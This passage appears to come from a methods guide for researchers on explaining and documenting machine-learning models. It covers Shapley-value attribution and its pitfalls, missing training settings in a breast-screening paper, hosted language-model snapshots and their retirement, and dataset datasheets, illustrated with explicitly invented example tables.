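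Suppose a patient has had three earlier hospital stays (feature A) and lives alone (feature B). The model's average prediction is 10% with neither feature known, 20% with only A known, 15% with only B known, and 35% with both known. Each feature's credit depends on which becomes known first, so the rule averages its credit over both orders.

| Order | Points for A | Points for B |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 20 − 10 = 10 | 35 − 20 = 15 |
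| B, then A | 35 − 15 = 20 | 15 − 10 = 5 |
| Average | 15 | 10 |

A receives 15 percentage points and B receives 10, which sum to the 25-point rise from 10% to 35%. For n features, the score of feature j is

φ_j = Σ_S [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S)]

S runs over every set of features that leaves out j, |S| is the number of features in S, and v(S) is the average prediction when only those features are known. The first bracket is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the features in S come before j, which is always ½ with two features. The second bracket is how much the average prediction changes when j is also known.

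Twenty variables can be combined into more than a million sets. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) explains that an exact shortcut exists for tree models. For most other models, the software works from a sample. To get a global ranking, researchers usually ignore the sign of each score and average its size over all patients.

The two scores don't show that A and B interact in this patient. A alone adds 10 points and B alone adds 5, so the other 10 points of the rise appear only when both are present, and the rule splits them equally. For another patient, A alone might give 25%, B alone 20%, and both together 35%. The scores would again be 15 and 10, although the features no longer interact, so a reader who sees only the scores can't tell the two patients apart.

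Readers can also misread the units. SHAP often divides up a tree model's log-odds instead of its probability, and a score of 0.3 in log-odds does not mean a change of 30 percentage points in probability. A paper therefore has to state which output the scores add up to.

For images, researchers usually show the scores as a *saliency map*, a heat map laid over the picture. The simplest kind colours each pixel by how quickly the output changes as that pixel changes. This can miss an important feature, as Sarpong and Commey show with the function f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x). The output rises by 0.993 as x goes from 0 to 1, but at x = 1 the curve is almost flat, with a slope of 0.034. Integrated Gradients averages the slope along the path from a reference image to the real one, and it gives x the full 0.993. Its scores depend on the choice of reference, such as a black image or a blurred one. In a 2026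 review of explainable AI in cancer imaging, Fotopoulos and colleagues found that most research favoured such visual displays over quantitative measures and that validation was insufficient.

### The comparison group and the twin feature

Every Shapley value compares the patient with some group, and changing the group can reverse the answer. The small regression from the previous section, with its weight of 0.02 for age, is enough to show this. In a linear model, the score of a feature is its weight multiplied by the patient's distance from the group's average. For a patient aged 75:

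compared with all patients, average age 60: 0.02 × (75 − 60) = +0.30

compared with a geriatric ward, average age 82: 0.02 × (75 − 82) = −0.14

Age raises this patient's predicted risk in one comparison and lowers it in the other, and both scores are correct. Sarpong and Commey argue that this dependence on the comparison is a fault only if authors omit the comparison they used or present their scores as the only possible ones.

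The scores also depend on the size of the group. SHAP's documentation suggests 100 randomly drawn training examples for neural networks, but *An empirical study of the effect of background data size* (2022) reports that both individual scores and overall rankings fluctuate when the sample is small.

Closely related features cause more trouble. Suppose the hospital's records hold both the number of earlier stays and the number of earlier discharges, which are equal for almost every patient. These three models would then make almost identical predictions:

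log-odds = −2 + 0.4 × stays

log-odds = −2 + 0.4 × discharges

log-odds = −2 + 1.4 × stays − 1.0 × discharges

For a patient with three hospital stays and three discharges, compared with an average of one each, stays score +0.8 and discharges score zero in the first model. In the second model, these scores are swapped. In the third, stays score +2.8 and discharges score −2.0, as if leaving hospital often protected the patient from returning. Most training settings discourage such large opposing weights, but measuring accuracy would not reveal them.

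Real data contain many pairs like this. *Working women and caste in India* (2019), a study of women's employment, found that household wealth and years of education were highly correlated, and cautions that a model may consistently use one of two such features and ignore the other. *From Prediction to Mechanism* reports that, in a benchmark on 24 collections of microbial DNA, preparing the data differently gave similar accuracy but substantially different top features. When the researchers recorded whether each microbe was present instead of how abundant it was, only about half of the top 25 features stayed the same.

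Even for one fixed model, the scores of twin features depend on how SHAP handles an unknown feature. SHAP can fill in the missing value from any patient in the comparison group. In the first of the three models, discharges then score zero, which is right in the sense that the model never uses them, but this method creates impossible combinations of values. Alternatively, SHAP can draw only on patients who match on the known features. Knowing the discharges then reveals the stays, so each feature gets +0.4, even though the model does not use discharges. Sarpong and Commey note that the two methods agree only if the features are independent, and they suggest filling in from any patient as the default for tree models.

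*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) presents cases in which exact Shapley values rank an irrelevant feature second or third, so the software's approximations are not the only cause of these problems. Giving twin features a single joint score is a partial remedy. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that separate scores fail even for some very simple functions with one group of correlated features, while group scores can succeed. For case A, the team could report one score for "previous use of the hospital", and readers would lose very little.

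### Methods that disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and finance companies. Twenty-one had often seen different methods give conflicting explanations of the same prediction. To measure the conflict, the team applied six methods to eight models and four datasets, which covered criminal defendants, loan applicants, news sentences and photographs. One measure was the overlap between the top k features of two methods:

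agreement = (number of features in both top-k lists) / k

For a neural network that predicted reoffending from seven features, different methods' top-five lists overlapped fairly well. This is weak evidence of agreement, because any two lists of five out of seven must share at least three. The order of the features is a better test. For 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, one method's ranking tended to reverse the other's for several defendants. On news text, most pairs put fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words in the same position.

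For photographs, the team compared SHAP with LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the outputs for slightly altered copies of the input. Their rankings of image patches had a correlation of 0.90, but two gradient-based methods, compared pixel by pixel, had a correlation of 0.001.

Some disagreement is expected because the methods measure different things. A slope shows what a tiny change to this defendant's record would do, while a Shapley value compares the defendant with a group. Sarpong and Commey therefore recommend checking that two methods explain the same output, use the same comparison and have run long enough before concluding that they really conflict.

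Krishna and colleagues showed pairs of conflicting explanations to academics and industry practitioners and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite method, or did not know how to decide. An author who has six methods available can also choose the one whose ranking suits the paper's argument. Readers can guard against this only if the paper names every method the author tried.

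### What a positive score does not imply

Many readers take a positive score to mean that raising the feature would raise the prediction. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that for flexible models this inference can be no better than guessing. Their theorem covers every method that is both *complete* and *linear*, which includes SHAP and Integrated Gradients. A method is complete if its scores sum to the difference between this prediction and the average one:

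φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φ_n = f(x) − average of f over the comparison group

A method for scoring features is linear if, whenever a model adds up separate functions of each feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function.

Suppose a model's only feature is length of stay, and it gives a patient who stayed seven days a risk of 35%, against an average of 10%. Completeness then requires the feature's score to be 25 percentage points. The score would be the same whether the predicted risk was still rising at day seven or had peaked at day five and was falling, so it doesn't show whether an extra day would raise or lower the prediction.

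The general proof constructs such pairs for any two kinds of behaviour near the patient, by bending the models elsewhere until their scores match. Suppose someone uses a score to decide whether the prediction is rising or falling. Let sensitivity be the chance of correctly recognising a falling prediction and specificity the chance of correctly recognising a rising one, each for the least favourable model. Then

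specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for both and so already reaches this limit.

The theorem applies only when the type of model is flexible enough to bend in this way, as neural networks are, and the comparison group includes people whose value differs enough from the patient's. It does not apply to linear models, because anyone who knows the comparison values can recover the weights from the scores. The theorem proves that misleading models exist but does not show how often training produces one.

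Bilodeau and colleagues ran experiments on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. They trained ten networks on each, with different random starts and similar accuracy, and picked 20 test examples. They then moved one feature at a time up and down by as much as a tenth of its range and recorded how the output changed. In almost every experiment, SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing at predicting the direction of the change and at identifying the features to which the output was most sensitive. Simpler methods that use only the model's behavior near the example sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images. The experiments did not include boosted trees, so we can't tell from them how badly SHAP would do in case A.

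Scores near zero can also be misread. Bilodeau and colleagues cite researchers who studied cancer drug trials and took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the trial's result. In the single-feature example, a score of zero means only that this prediction equals the average prediction.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then querying the model directly. If the team in case A wants to tell readers how length of stay affects the predicted risk for a typical patient, it can set the stay to each value from five to nine days, keep the other 19 variables fixed, and print the five predictions. This takes less than a second and requires no theory of how to divide credit among the variables.

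### The dead salmon

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and ran an analysis that was standard at the time. The analysis marked parts of the salmon's brain as responding to the emotions in the pictures. The researchers had tested many spots in the brain without correcting for the number of tests, so some spots passed the test by chance.

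Méloux and colleagues took the title of their paper from this experiment and applied its logic to BERT, a language model whose weights they had set at random and never trained. They fed it 300 sentences from film reviews. Several patterns in its internal activity correlated "significantly" with whether the review was positive, and a simple classifier trained on this activity could partly predict this. They acknowledge that a standard correction would remove the correlations, but the classifier's success is harder to dismiss. An untrained network still passes on information about the words it receives, and the classifier can learn to use that information even though the network has learned nothing about films.

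Researchers have shown that saliency maps can look just as plausible after a network's weights are randomised. A map that highlights the outline of a tumour may therefore reflect the edges in the picture rather than anything the network learned about tumours.

The check that follows is to run the same method on a randomised model and compare the results. For a neural network, the researchers keep the architecture, replace the weights with random numbers, and compute the scores again. The team in case A can instead shuffle the readmission outcomes among patients, train new trees on the nonsense data, and compute SHAP values for those. If it does this B times, it can calculate

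p = (1 + number of randomised models whose score is at least as large) / (B + 1)

With 20 randomised models, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or just under 0.05. If earlier stays have an average score of 0.30 in the real model and at most 0.05 in each of the 20 randomised ones, chance is a poor explanation of the difference. The Shapley values of the randomised models would still sum exactly to their predictions, so an exact sum is no evidence that a model has learned anything.

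Méloux and colleagues call this check "a low bar". It cannot help with twin features, for example, because incompatible explanations can all beat the randomised model. When the evidence fits several explanations, they recommend reporting all of them.

### Influence on the model is not influence on the patient

Most of the 76 health-record studies that Caterson and colleagues reviewed emphasised using explanations to reason about causes. The scores alone cannot support such reasoning, because they describe how a model's output depends on its inputs, and the model learned from associations in its data.

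*Development and validation of interpretable machine learning models*, a study of fertility treatment, describes a model that predicts whether treatment will lead to a live birth. Embryo quality and the woman's age can both have high SHAP scores. The study cautions that neither score is evidence that changing the feature would change the chance of a birth, since several of the predictors are correlated and other causes may be missing from the data. Embryo quality, for example, may partly reflect the woman's age and the health of the eggs. If a clinic found a way to improve only the traits that staff use to grade embryos, the model would predict more births, but the actual number might not rise.

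Many authors now warn that importance scores do not establish causes. *Construction of an interpretable prediction model for poor functional outcome*, a study of bleeding in the brain, states that "SHAP quantifies feature importance within the trained model and does not infer causality". But this warning appears under a "causal inference analysis" heading, beside a diagram of hypothesised pathways. A disclaimer does little good if the surrounding text encourages readers to draw causal conclusions. In case A, the sickest patients take the most medicines, so the discussion should not recommend prescribing fewer merely because the number of medicines scored highly.

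### What papers state and what they should

Few papers give readers enough information to judge the scores. Caterson and colleagues reviewed 76 studies published between 2017 and 2023, of which 63 used SHAP. Only one of the studies that used SHAP or LIME reported the settings. *CLE-SH* (Kim, Lee and Seo, 2024) examined 33 medical papers that used SHAP, all from the first week of April 2024. More than 80% had no plot of how a feature's score varies with its value, which might have shown an interaction. Most papers that displayed only some of the features gave no reason for the number they chose, such as 10 or 20.

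One week's papers are a small sample, but reviews of particular diseases found similar gaps. In *Artificial Intelligence for Multi-omics Breast Cancer Subtype Prediction and Discovery*, 22 of 59 studies used attribution or importance scores, and only one study tested whether its explanations were stable, faithful or robust. A review of kidney disease models, *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction*, found that only 16 of 169 studies used any explanation method. The sepsis studies covered by *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction* often included explanations, but these were usually global rankings and seldom addressed single patients.

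Readers may not know which model the scores describe. ShangGuan, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Comments on “Machine learning and SHAP value interpretation…”*, tried to replicate a paper on diet, heart disease and cancer. They concluded that the original paper's SHAP results might have come from a model that left out the patients' baseline features.

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for papers that use attribution scores. It is not an agreed standard, but a filled-in example for a credit model takes only a paragraph. The table adapts the most useful items to case A and adds an item on retraining and a statement that the scores have no causal meaning. The details in the table are invented.

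| Item | What the team in case A could write |
|---|---|
| Model and output | Scores explain the final 20-variable model and divide up its log-odds of readmission |
| Method and software | TreeSHAP in the Python package shap, version 0.46.0; we tried no other method |
| Comparison data | 1,000 admissions drawn at random from the training data |
| Unknown features | Filled in from any comparison patient; earlier stays and earlier discharges scored as one group |
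| Scope | The ranking averages the size of scores over 8,000 test admissions; the bar chart shows one patient |
| Stability | In 20 models retrained on resampled patients, previous hospital use always ranked first; length of stay ranked anywhere from second to ninth |
| Randomised check | In 20 models trained on shuffled outcomes, no feature's average score exceeded 0.05 |
| Causal meaning | The scores describe the model and do not show that changing a feature would change a patient's risk |

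The stability row takes the most computing because the team has to train the model 20 more times, but for a model this small that takes only minutes. It may also change the paper, because a team that learns that length of stay can fall from second place to ninth will probably not base a paragraph of its discussion on the second-place ranking.

### Changing the words in case B

The social scientists in case B have no table of features to shuffle. They could treat each word of an interview answer as a feature, but leaving words out produces broken sentences, and computing a Shapley value for every word would take a huge number of paid queries. Sarpong and Commey consider attribution for large language models largely an open problem, partly because it is unclear whether the unit should be a word, a phrase or a whole document.

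The researchers can instead test a narrow question directly, as Bilodeau and colleagues recommend. Suppose they suspect that the model assigns "distrust" whenever an answer contains strong words such as "betrayed", whatever the speaker means. They draw 300 answers containing such words and replace each strong word with a milder one, such as "let down". Two human coders who do not see the model's labels confirm that each edited answer still belongs in the same category. Without this check, the model might be right to change a label because the edit changed the answer's meaning.

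They also need something to compare the result with. Because a language model's answers vary between runs, they send the original 300 answers a second time without any changes. They then send a third version in which they have reworded something harmless, such as "last year" to "a year ago". The results might look like this (invented numbers):

| Version of the 300 answers | Labels that changed |
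|---|---|
| Same wording, second run | 6 (2%) |
| Harmless rewording | 15 (5%) |
| Strong word replaced by a milder one | 84 (28%) |

With 300 answers, the last figure has a margin of error of about five percentage points either way, so neither random variation nor rewording in general can explain it. The researchers could report that the model's labels depend on strong language in about a quarter of such answers, even where human coders see no difference in meaning. The figure applies only to the model snapshot and prompt they used, but readers would learn from it that the study may overcount distrust among people who speak bluntly.

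## Identifying the model: version, architecture and optimisation

An attribution score or an accuracy figure applies to one particular model. Readers can use it only if they know which model, and another team can check it only by obtaining the same model or building a similar one. Authors who trained their own model therefore have to describe how they trained it, and authors who used someone else's have to identify it exactly.

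### What another team needs to rebuild a model

Suppose the team in case A also trains a small neural network on its 20 patient variables. Between input and output the network has two layers, with 64 and 32 units. Every unit has one weight for each of its inputs plus a constant, so the number of weights is

(20 × 64 + 64) + (64 × 32 + 32) + (32 × 1 + 1) = 3,457

This and the function that each unit applies define the architecture. The values of the 3,457 weights depend on how the team trains the network. *PRAISE* (Achterweust, Groot Nibbelink and colleagues, 2026), a guide for scientists who do not program, explains most of the training choices. The table lists them with invented entries for case A.

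| Detail | What it changes | What the team could write |
|---|---|---|
| Layers and size | How complicated a pattern the network can represent | Two layers of 64 and 32 units, each passing on its total if positive and zero otherwise |
| Starting weights | Where training begins, and so where it may end up | Random, by the software's default method |
| Loss function | Which errors count most in training | Cross-entropy, with no extra weight for readmitted patients |
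| Optimiser and learning rate | How far the weights move in each round | Adam, 0.001 throughout |
| Batch size | How many patients each adjustment draws on | 128 |
| Stopping rule | How closely the network fits the training patients | Stop after 10 passes without improvement on the validation patients; keep the best weights |
| Random seeds | Who lands in which group, the starting weights and the order of the batches | 11 for the split, 12 for training |
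| Data augmentation | Which altered copies of the examples the network also sees | None |
| Hardware and software | Small numerical differences, and whether the code runs at all | One graphics processor (model named); Python 3.13, PyTorch 2.11 |

The *loss function* is the formula for the error that training reduces. Cross-entropy, the usual choice for yes-or-no outcomes, is −log p for a patient who was readmitted and −log(1 − p) for one who was not, where p is the predicted risk. Developers often count the rarer outcome several times so that the network does not neglect it. If the team counts every readmitted patient nine times, the network learns to output q instead of the true risk p:

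q = 9p / (9p + 1 − p)

A patient with a true risk of 10% then gets a prediction of 50%. If another team left out the extra weight, its model would rank patients in much the same order but predict far lower risks, and a ward using the original threshold would miss many of the patients it was meant to flag.

The *learning rate* is the step size η in the training rule. Take a single weight w and an error of w², which is smallest at w = 0. The slope is 2w, so each round replaces w with (1 − 2η)w. At η = 0.1 the weight shrinks by a fifth per round and settles near zero. At η = 1.1 each round multiplies it by −1.2, and the error grows without limit. Many developers also use *momentum*, which carries part of the last step into the next:

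step = β × previous step + η × slope

With β = 0.9 and a steady slope, the steps grow to ten times their original length. A team that knows η but not β could therefore be wrong about the step size by a factor of ten.

Achterweust and colleagues mention 64:16:20 as a conventional split between training, validation and test data. For case A's 40,000 admissions, that is 25,600 for training, 6,400 for validation and the 8,000 test admissions. The team uses the validation patients to decide when to stop training. Error on the training patients usually keeps falling because the network starts to learn their peculiarities, while error on the validation patients eventually rises. One pass through the training data, called an *epoch*, takes 200 rounds with batches of 128, so a reader needs the batch size to work out that "30 epochs" means 6,000 rounds.

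The team's main model, the boosted trees, needs a shorter description. It has no starting weights, and its main settings are the number of trees, their maximum depth and how much each new tree contributes. For either model, the team can avoid most omissions by publishing the training code with a list of the software versions.

### The missing settings of a breast-screening model

Large companies with expert staff also leave such settings out. *International evaluation of an AI system for breast cancer screening* (McKinney and colleagues, 2020), published in *Nature*, described a Google system as capable of surpassing human experts at predicting breast cancer from mammograms (X-ray images of the breast). That October, *Nature* published an objection, *Transparency and reproducibility in artificial intelligence* (Haibe-Kains, Adam and colleagues, 2020), which argued that other researchers could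 not reproduce the training from the description.

The system combined three networks, known as the lesion, breast and case models. Haibe-Kains and colleagues listed what the paper gave for each:

| Model | Learning rate | Changes in the learning rate | Optimiser | Momentum (β) | Batch size | Epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lesion | Not given | Not given | Gradient descent with momentum | Not given | 4 | Not given |
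| Breast | 0.0001 | Given | Adam | Does not apply | Unclear | 120,000 |
| Case | Not given | Not given | Not given | Does not apply | 2 | Not given |

Eight of the 16 applicable settings were missing, and one more was unclear. McKinney and colleagues gave neither η nor β for the lesion model, so readers could not work out the size of the steps. They also left out the settings for data augmentation, which here meant random changes to the images. Haibe-Kains and colleagues note that such changes can considerably affect a model's performance.

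McKinney and colleagues published the original paper without training code, explaining that the code depended heavily on Google's internal tools and hardware. They said their written description was detailed enough for others to replicate the work with public software. Haibe-Kains and colleagues replied that even a long description is a poor substitute for the code, because small details in it can markedly affect the results.

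In their published reply, McKinney's team thanked the critics for pointing out the omissions. They supplied the requested settings and more detail about the augmentation in an addendum to the original paper. They also noted that any researcher could apply for access to their largest dataset, and that another group had already published results on it. The American images belonged to a hospital system, so Google could not share them.

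They declined to release the remaining code or the trained model. Most of the work, they wrote, built on open-source software that Google had already published. Much of the rest moved data around and coordinated training on the company's own computers, and was "of scant scientific value". They gave four reasons for keeping the model back:

- Regulators commonly treat such software as a medical device, and releasing it without oversight could lead to misuse.
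- Nobody had settled who would be liable for harm.
- Medical technology has to remain commercially sustainable.
- A model's weights can expose information about the patients in its training data.

The addendum shows that Google's researchers had the missing settings and were willing to publish them, but did so only after a public complaint. The argument about the code is harder to settle, since outsiders can't judge the scientific value of code they haven't seen. But concerns about misuse, liability and patient privacy are mainly reasons to withhold the weights and have little bearing on the code that produced them.

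Haibe-Kains and colleagues had also suggested compromises, such as publishing the code with small artificial examples, letting a few independent investigators examine the data, or releasing the model's predictions together with the correct answers. The last option seems especially reasonable because it would have let anyone recompute the reported accuracy without giving them a working medical device.

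Google's later papers describe the system more fully. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* explains the structure of version 1.2 in a few sentences. One network examines all four images of a woman's breasts, a second marks suspicious areas, and a third combines their results to score each area. The final prediction is the highest of these scores:

score for the woman = max(s₁, s₂, …, s_k)

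According to the same passage, Google trained the system on data from 63,918 women from the UK and 12,224 from the USA. Nobody could rebuild the system from this passage, but it does explain how the system reaches a decision, so a company can evidently explain that much without releasing any weights.

### A version number and a threshold

Authors who use a commercial product usually can't describe its training, but they can give its version, which can affect the results. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* (Larsen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared two versions of Transpara, a product that scores mammograms from 1 to 10, on the same 117,709 examinations from Norway's screening programme. Radiologists had found 737 cancers at these screenings. Version 1.7 gave the highest score to 87.1% of these cancers, and version 2.1 to 93.5%.

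Totals can also stay almost the same while the patients change. A further 200 women received a cancer diagnosis between screenings. The older version had given the highest score to 90 of them and the newer one to 89, but 24 women had lost the highest score and 23 others had gained it. According to the manufacturer, version 2.1 has a changed architecture and more varied training data. If a paper names only "Transpara", without the version, readers cannot tell which women the product would have flagged.

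Even a version number may not be enough to identify a model. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) describes running version 1.2 of Google's system alongside normal care at two London screening services. In the first weeks, the system marked 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other for recall, while the first human reader recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. The researchers changed the decision threshold without retraining the model, and the system's rates fell to 6.7% and 10%. The mix of women also varied from week to week, so the threshold may not explain the whole drop. Both sets of figures come from version 1.2, so a hospital manager would also need to know which threshold produced each set.

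### What the name of a hosted model leaves open

If the researchers in case B wrote only that they labelled their interviews with GPT-4o, readers would not know which snapshot they used, because OpenAI released snapshots under that name in May, August and November 2024.

How the researchers accessed the model also matters. They might have used the provider's programming interface, a cloud company or an intermediary that passes requests on to many models. *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress* (Dong, Locatelli and colleagues, 2026) warns that these routes can differ in version, default settings and even which model responds. It cites research suggesting that some services that claim to offer a leading model may supply a different one. An author who used an intermediary can report which model they requested but may be unable to confirm that it was the one used.

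A chat website may give the model memories of earlier conversations as well as standing instructions. If memory is switched on and a researcher discusses the study's hypothesis about distrust with the chatbot in the morning, that conversation could influence the labels when the researcher uses the same account to label interviews in the afternoon. Web search causes a similar problem because the pages it finds change over time. Sending separate requests through a programming interface, with memory and search switched off, avoids both problems.

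Providers may also remove settings from newer models. If users can no longer choose the *temperature*, which controls how randomly the model picks each word, anyone repeating an earlier study on the newer model can't use the original value. Researchers who couldn't set the temperature should say so, because a missing value looks like an oversight.

A snapshot is supposed to rule out unannounced changes, and OpenAI promises that it "won't make changes that impact the outputs" of its snapshots. *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance* (Angermeir, Amougou et al., 2025) quotes this promise and notes that nobody has yet shown to what extent it holds in practice.

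Researchers can make a partial check themselves. Those in case B could set aside 200 answers and have the model label them on the first and last days of labelling. In the earlier test, sending the same answers twice changed 2% of the labels. If 9% differed between the first and last days, the model or the system around it would probably have changed, and the researchers would have to relabel the interviews or report the problem.

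### An audit of 74,029 papers

Dong and colleagues measured how often researchers identify their models and how long those models last. They took all 74,029 readable papers published since 2018 in the ACL Anthology, the main archive of research on language technology, as of 24 June 2026. They used Gemma 4, an open-weight language model, to list the models that each paper's authors had run, excluding those they only cited. The researchers checked 425 of the listed models by hand and found 94.6% accuracy. They then repeated the whole extraction with a second language model, and its results matched the first model's 96.7% of the time.

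They then matched closed models, which users can access only through a provider, to the retirement dates that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic publish. Since 2023, nearly half of the papers have used a closed model from one of these companies. Over the whole period, 20,575 papers used one, and 95% of those used an OpenAI model.

| Finding | Count | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions of closed models that give an exact snapshot | 7,909 of 56,359 | 14.0% |
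| Papers that rely on at least one deprecated version | 14,723 of 20,575 | 71.6% |
| Papers that rely on at least one version already shut down | 7,067 of 20,575 | 34.3% |

When a provider *deprecates* a model, it announces that the model will be retired, so a deprecated version may still work for months. The last row is more serious because nobody can rerun those experiments through an official service. In 1,348 papers, every model used from the three companies had been retired.

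Dong and colleagues call their figures lower bounds because they could not match vague names such as "ChatGPT" to any date. Vague names could also make the figures too high. By July 2026 OpenAI had deprecated the May 2024 snapshot of GPT-4o but not the August or November ones, so a paper that says only "GPT-4o" may have used a version that was not deprecated. The 14% figure doesn't depend on retirement dates. It is also striking because these authors study language models and should be more aware of snapshots than most.

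Some versions are retired in less time than a journal takes to review a paper. According to dates that Dong and colleagues compiled, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 preview lasted from February to July 2025, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet lasted exactly a year. In March 2023, OpenAI gave three days' notice before retiring code-davinci-002, a model that programmers used. But the first GPT-4 snapshot remained available for three years.

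A published finding about a model can still be true after the model is shut down, but other researchers then have to test it on a different model. If their result differs, they can't easily tell whether the original finding was wrong or the two models simply differ.

### Trying to repeat the studies

Angermeir and colleagues tried to rerun published experiments with language models. They started from 85 papers at two software engineering conferences in 2024. Of these, 69 used OpenAI's models, and 18 of the 69 seemed to come with complete code and data. The team could run only five of the 18 and fully reproduced none of them, though it partly reproduced two.

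Dong and colleagues mistakenly cite this result as none of 85 OpenAI-based studies. The correct figure is none of five, because the 85 include papers that used no OpenAI model and the team did not rerun most of the others. That is still a poor result, but it does not show that the other 64 OpenAI-based studies would have failed.

For each of the five studies, the team repeated the experiment up to 30 times and counted an original figure as likely to be reproducible if it lay within the middle 95% of the new ones. One study had reported that GPT-4 translated programs written in Python into other programming languages with a success rate of 79.9%. In 15 new runs, the middle 95% of the rates lay between 45.6% and 55.3%. The paper did not specify which snapshot of GPT-4 it used, so the team had to choose one. Readers cannot tell whether the difference comes from that choice or from something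 else in the setup.

An exact name would not always have helped. Another study reported using the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI shut down in September 2024. Angermeir and colleagues used a later version, and only 5 of the 26 original figures fell within the new range. Four of the five repetitions relied on two snapshots that OpenAI had scheduled for shutdown on 23 October 2026. If the company kept to its schedule, nobody can rerun those four now either.

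Of the 85 papers, 35 came without code or data, and another 15 had material too incomplete to recover. Of the 18 that looked usable, six had missing files, six had problems with software versions, and about five were affected by retired models. Eight of the 85 identified their model only by a phrase such as "LLM" or "ChatGPT". An author can prevent all of these problems except the retirement of the model.

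### Four items for a hosted model

Dong and colleagues propose that, for any kind of model, authors first give the exact version, the dates of use, the prompts, the settings and the number of runs. They add four items for hosted models. Two of these, the deprecation status and the plan for what happens after the model is retired, had no counterpart in the four existing checklists they compared. The entries for case B are invented, except for the snapshot's status.

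| Item | What the researchers in case B could write |
|---|---|
| Access platform and interface | OpenAI's own programming interface, United States region; separate requests without memory, web search or other tools |
| Deprecation status | gpt-4o-2024-11-20 was still available, with no retirement date on OpenAI's deprecations page on 22 July 2026 |
| Plan for replication after retirement | We release all 15,000 labels; we also labelled the interviews with a named open-weight model and report its accuracy |
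| Usage and cost | 15,000 requests (5,000 answers, three runs each), about 6 million tokens, about $16 |

The third item is the most useful. Saved labels let other researchers repeat the statistical analysis for as long as the file exists, but they can't show how the retired model would label a new interview. For that, researchers need the open-weight substitute. If authors can provide neither, Dong and colleagues also accept a plain statement that exact replication will become impossible. The cost item helps other groups judge whether they could afford to repeat the study, and Dong and colleagues ask reviewers not to penalise anyone for a small budget.

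A researcher can keep a copy of an open-weight model, so retirement is not a problem, but the name alone is still not enough to identify it. One family can contain models with one billion weights and models with 70 billion, and in the audit 19% of mentions of open-weight models gave no size. Users also often shrink a model by storing each weight with fewer digits (*quantisation*), which can alter its outputs. Dong and colleagues set a good example by giving the full name of the model they used as their instrument, google/gemma-4-31B-it, along with the code of the exact file revision, the numerical precision and the version of the software that ran it.

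### What developers keep secret, and why

Even a careful author can't find out some details of a model. OpenAI's March 2023 technical report on GPT-4 gave no details of the model's architecture, size, hardware, training method or training data. The company cited competition and the safety implications of such large models. The safety concern is that a detailed description could help others build equally powerful models and use them less carefully.

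These interests are real, but they justify withholding some details more than others. Trained weights are the most useful to someone who wants to misuse a model, because that person can run them immediately. A complete training recipe is useful mainly to organisations that can afford the computing. The date of a snapshot or the existence of a hidden standing instruction is of little help to a rival or a criminal. McKinney's team made this kind of distinction when it published its settings but withheld its weights.

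Competition is a good explanation for a company's silence, but it gives readers no reason to trust a result. Haibe-Kains and colleagues argue that withholding key materials turns a scientific publication into "a promotion of a closed technology". They point to genomics, where researchers have shared complex software and sensitive data for decades under rules that journals enforce, and they want an even higher standard where patients' lives are at stake. This criticism applies most strongly when developers publish claims about their own system. The researchers in case B are customers and can't disclose what their provider never told them.

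The researchers can do without most architectural details because they can compare the model's labels with those of human coders to see how well it labels their interviews. Architecture matters more if a service combines several models and sends easy and hard requests to different ones. The labels would then come from models with different error rates, and the researchers might never know which model labelled which answer. This is another reason to request a named snapshot instead of using a chat website.

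### Wording for a missing detail

A useful statement identifies the missing detail, who holds it, and what readers cannot do because it is missing. The examples below are invented.

| Situation | Possible wording |
|---|---|
| The provider publishes nothing | "OpenAI does not publish the architecture, size or training settings of gpt-4o-2024-11-20. Other researchers cannot rebuild the model, and we cannot say how these choices affected our labels." |
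| A manufacturer refuses a request | "We used version 2.1 and treated a score of 10 as positive. In March 2026 we asked the manufacturer for the training settings. It declined, citing commercial confidentiality." |
| The authors keep back their own weights | "We do not release the weights because they could reveal information about patients. We publish the training code, all settings, and the predicted risk and outcome for each test admission, without other patient data." |
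| The authors failed to record it | "We requested 'gpt-4o' between 2 and 6 June 2025 and did not record which snapshot answered. We cannot now establish this." |

The last statement is embarrassing to write, but it saves anyone replicating the work from searching for a detail that no longer exists. Authors should also avoid writing that the architecture of a commercial model "is unknown", because its developer knows it. Unofficial estimates of the size of such models circulate widely, and an author who repeats one should say who made it and what evidence supports it.

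## Describing the training data

Two teams that use the same architecture, settings and seeds will still get different models if they train on data from different patients, so a report also needs to describe the data. In electronics, every component comes with a datasheet that lists its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues borrowed this format in *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018) and proposed a similar datasheet for every dataset.

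The format has more than fifty questions, according to *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022). They deal with why someone made the dataset, what it covers, how people collected and processed it, what it is suitable for, and who distributes and maintains it. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) lists some of them: who paid for the dataset, whether it contains every possible case or only a sample, and whether data about people came from those people or from third parties.

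Answering a datasheet's fifty questions takes time. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* includes full datasheets for three popular datasets but uses a shorter format for the rest because there are so many. The time matters less for a typical paper, which has only one or two datasets to describe.

### Why each item affects the results

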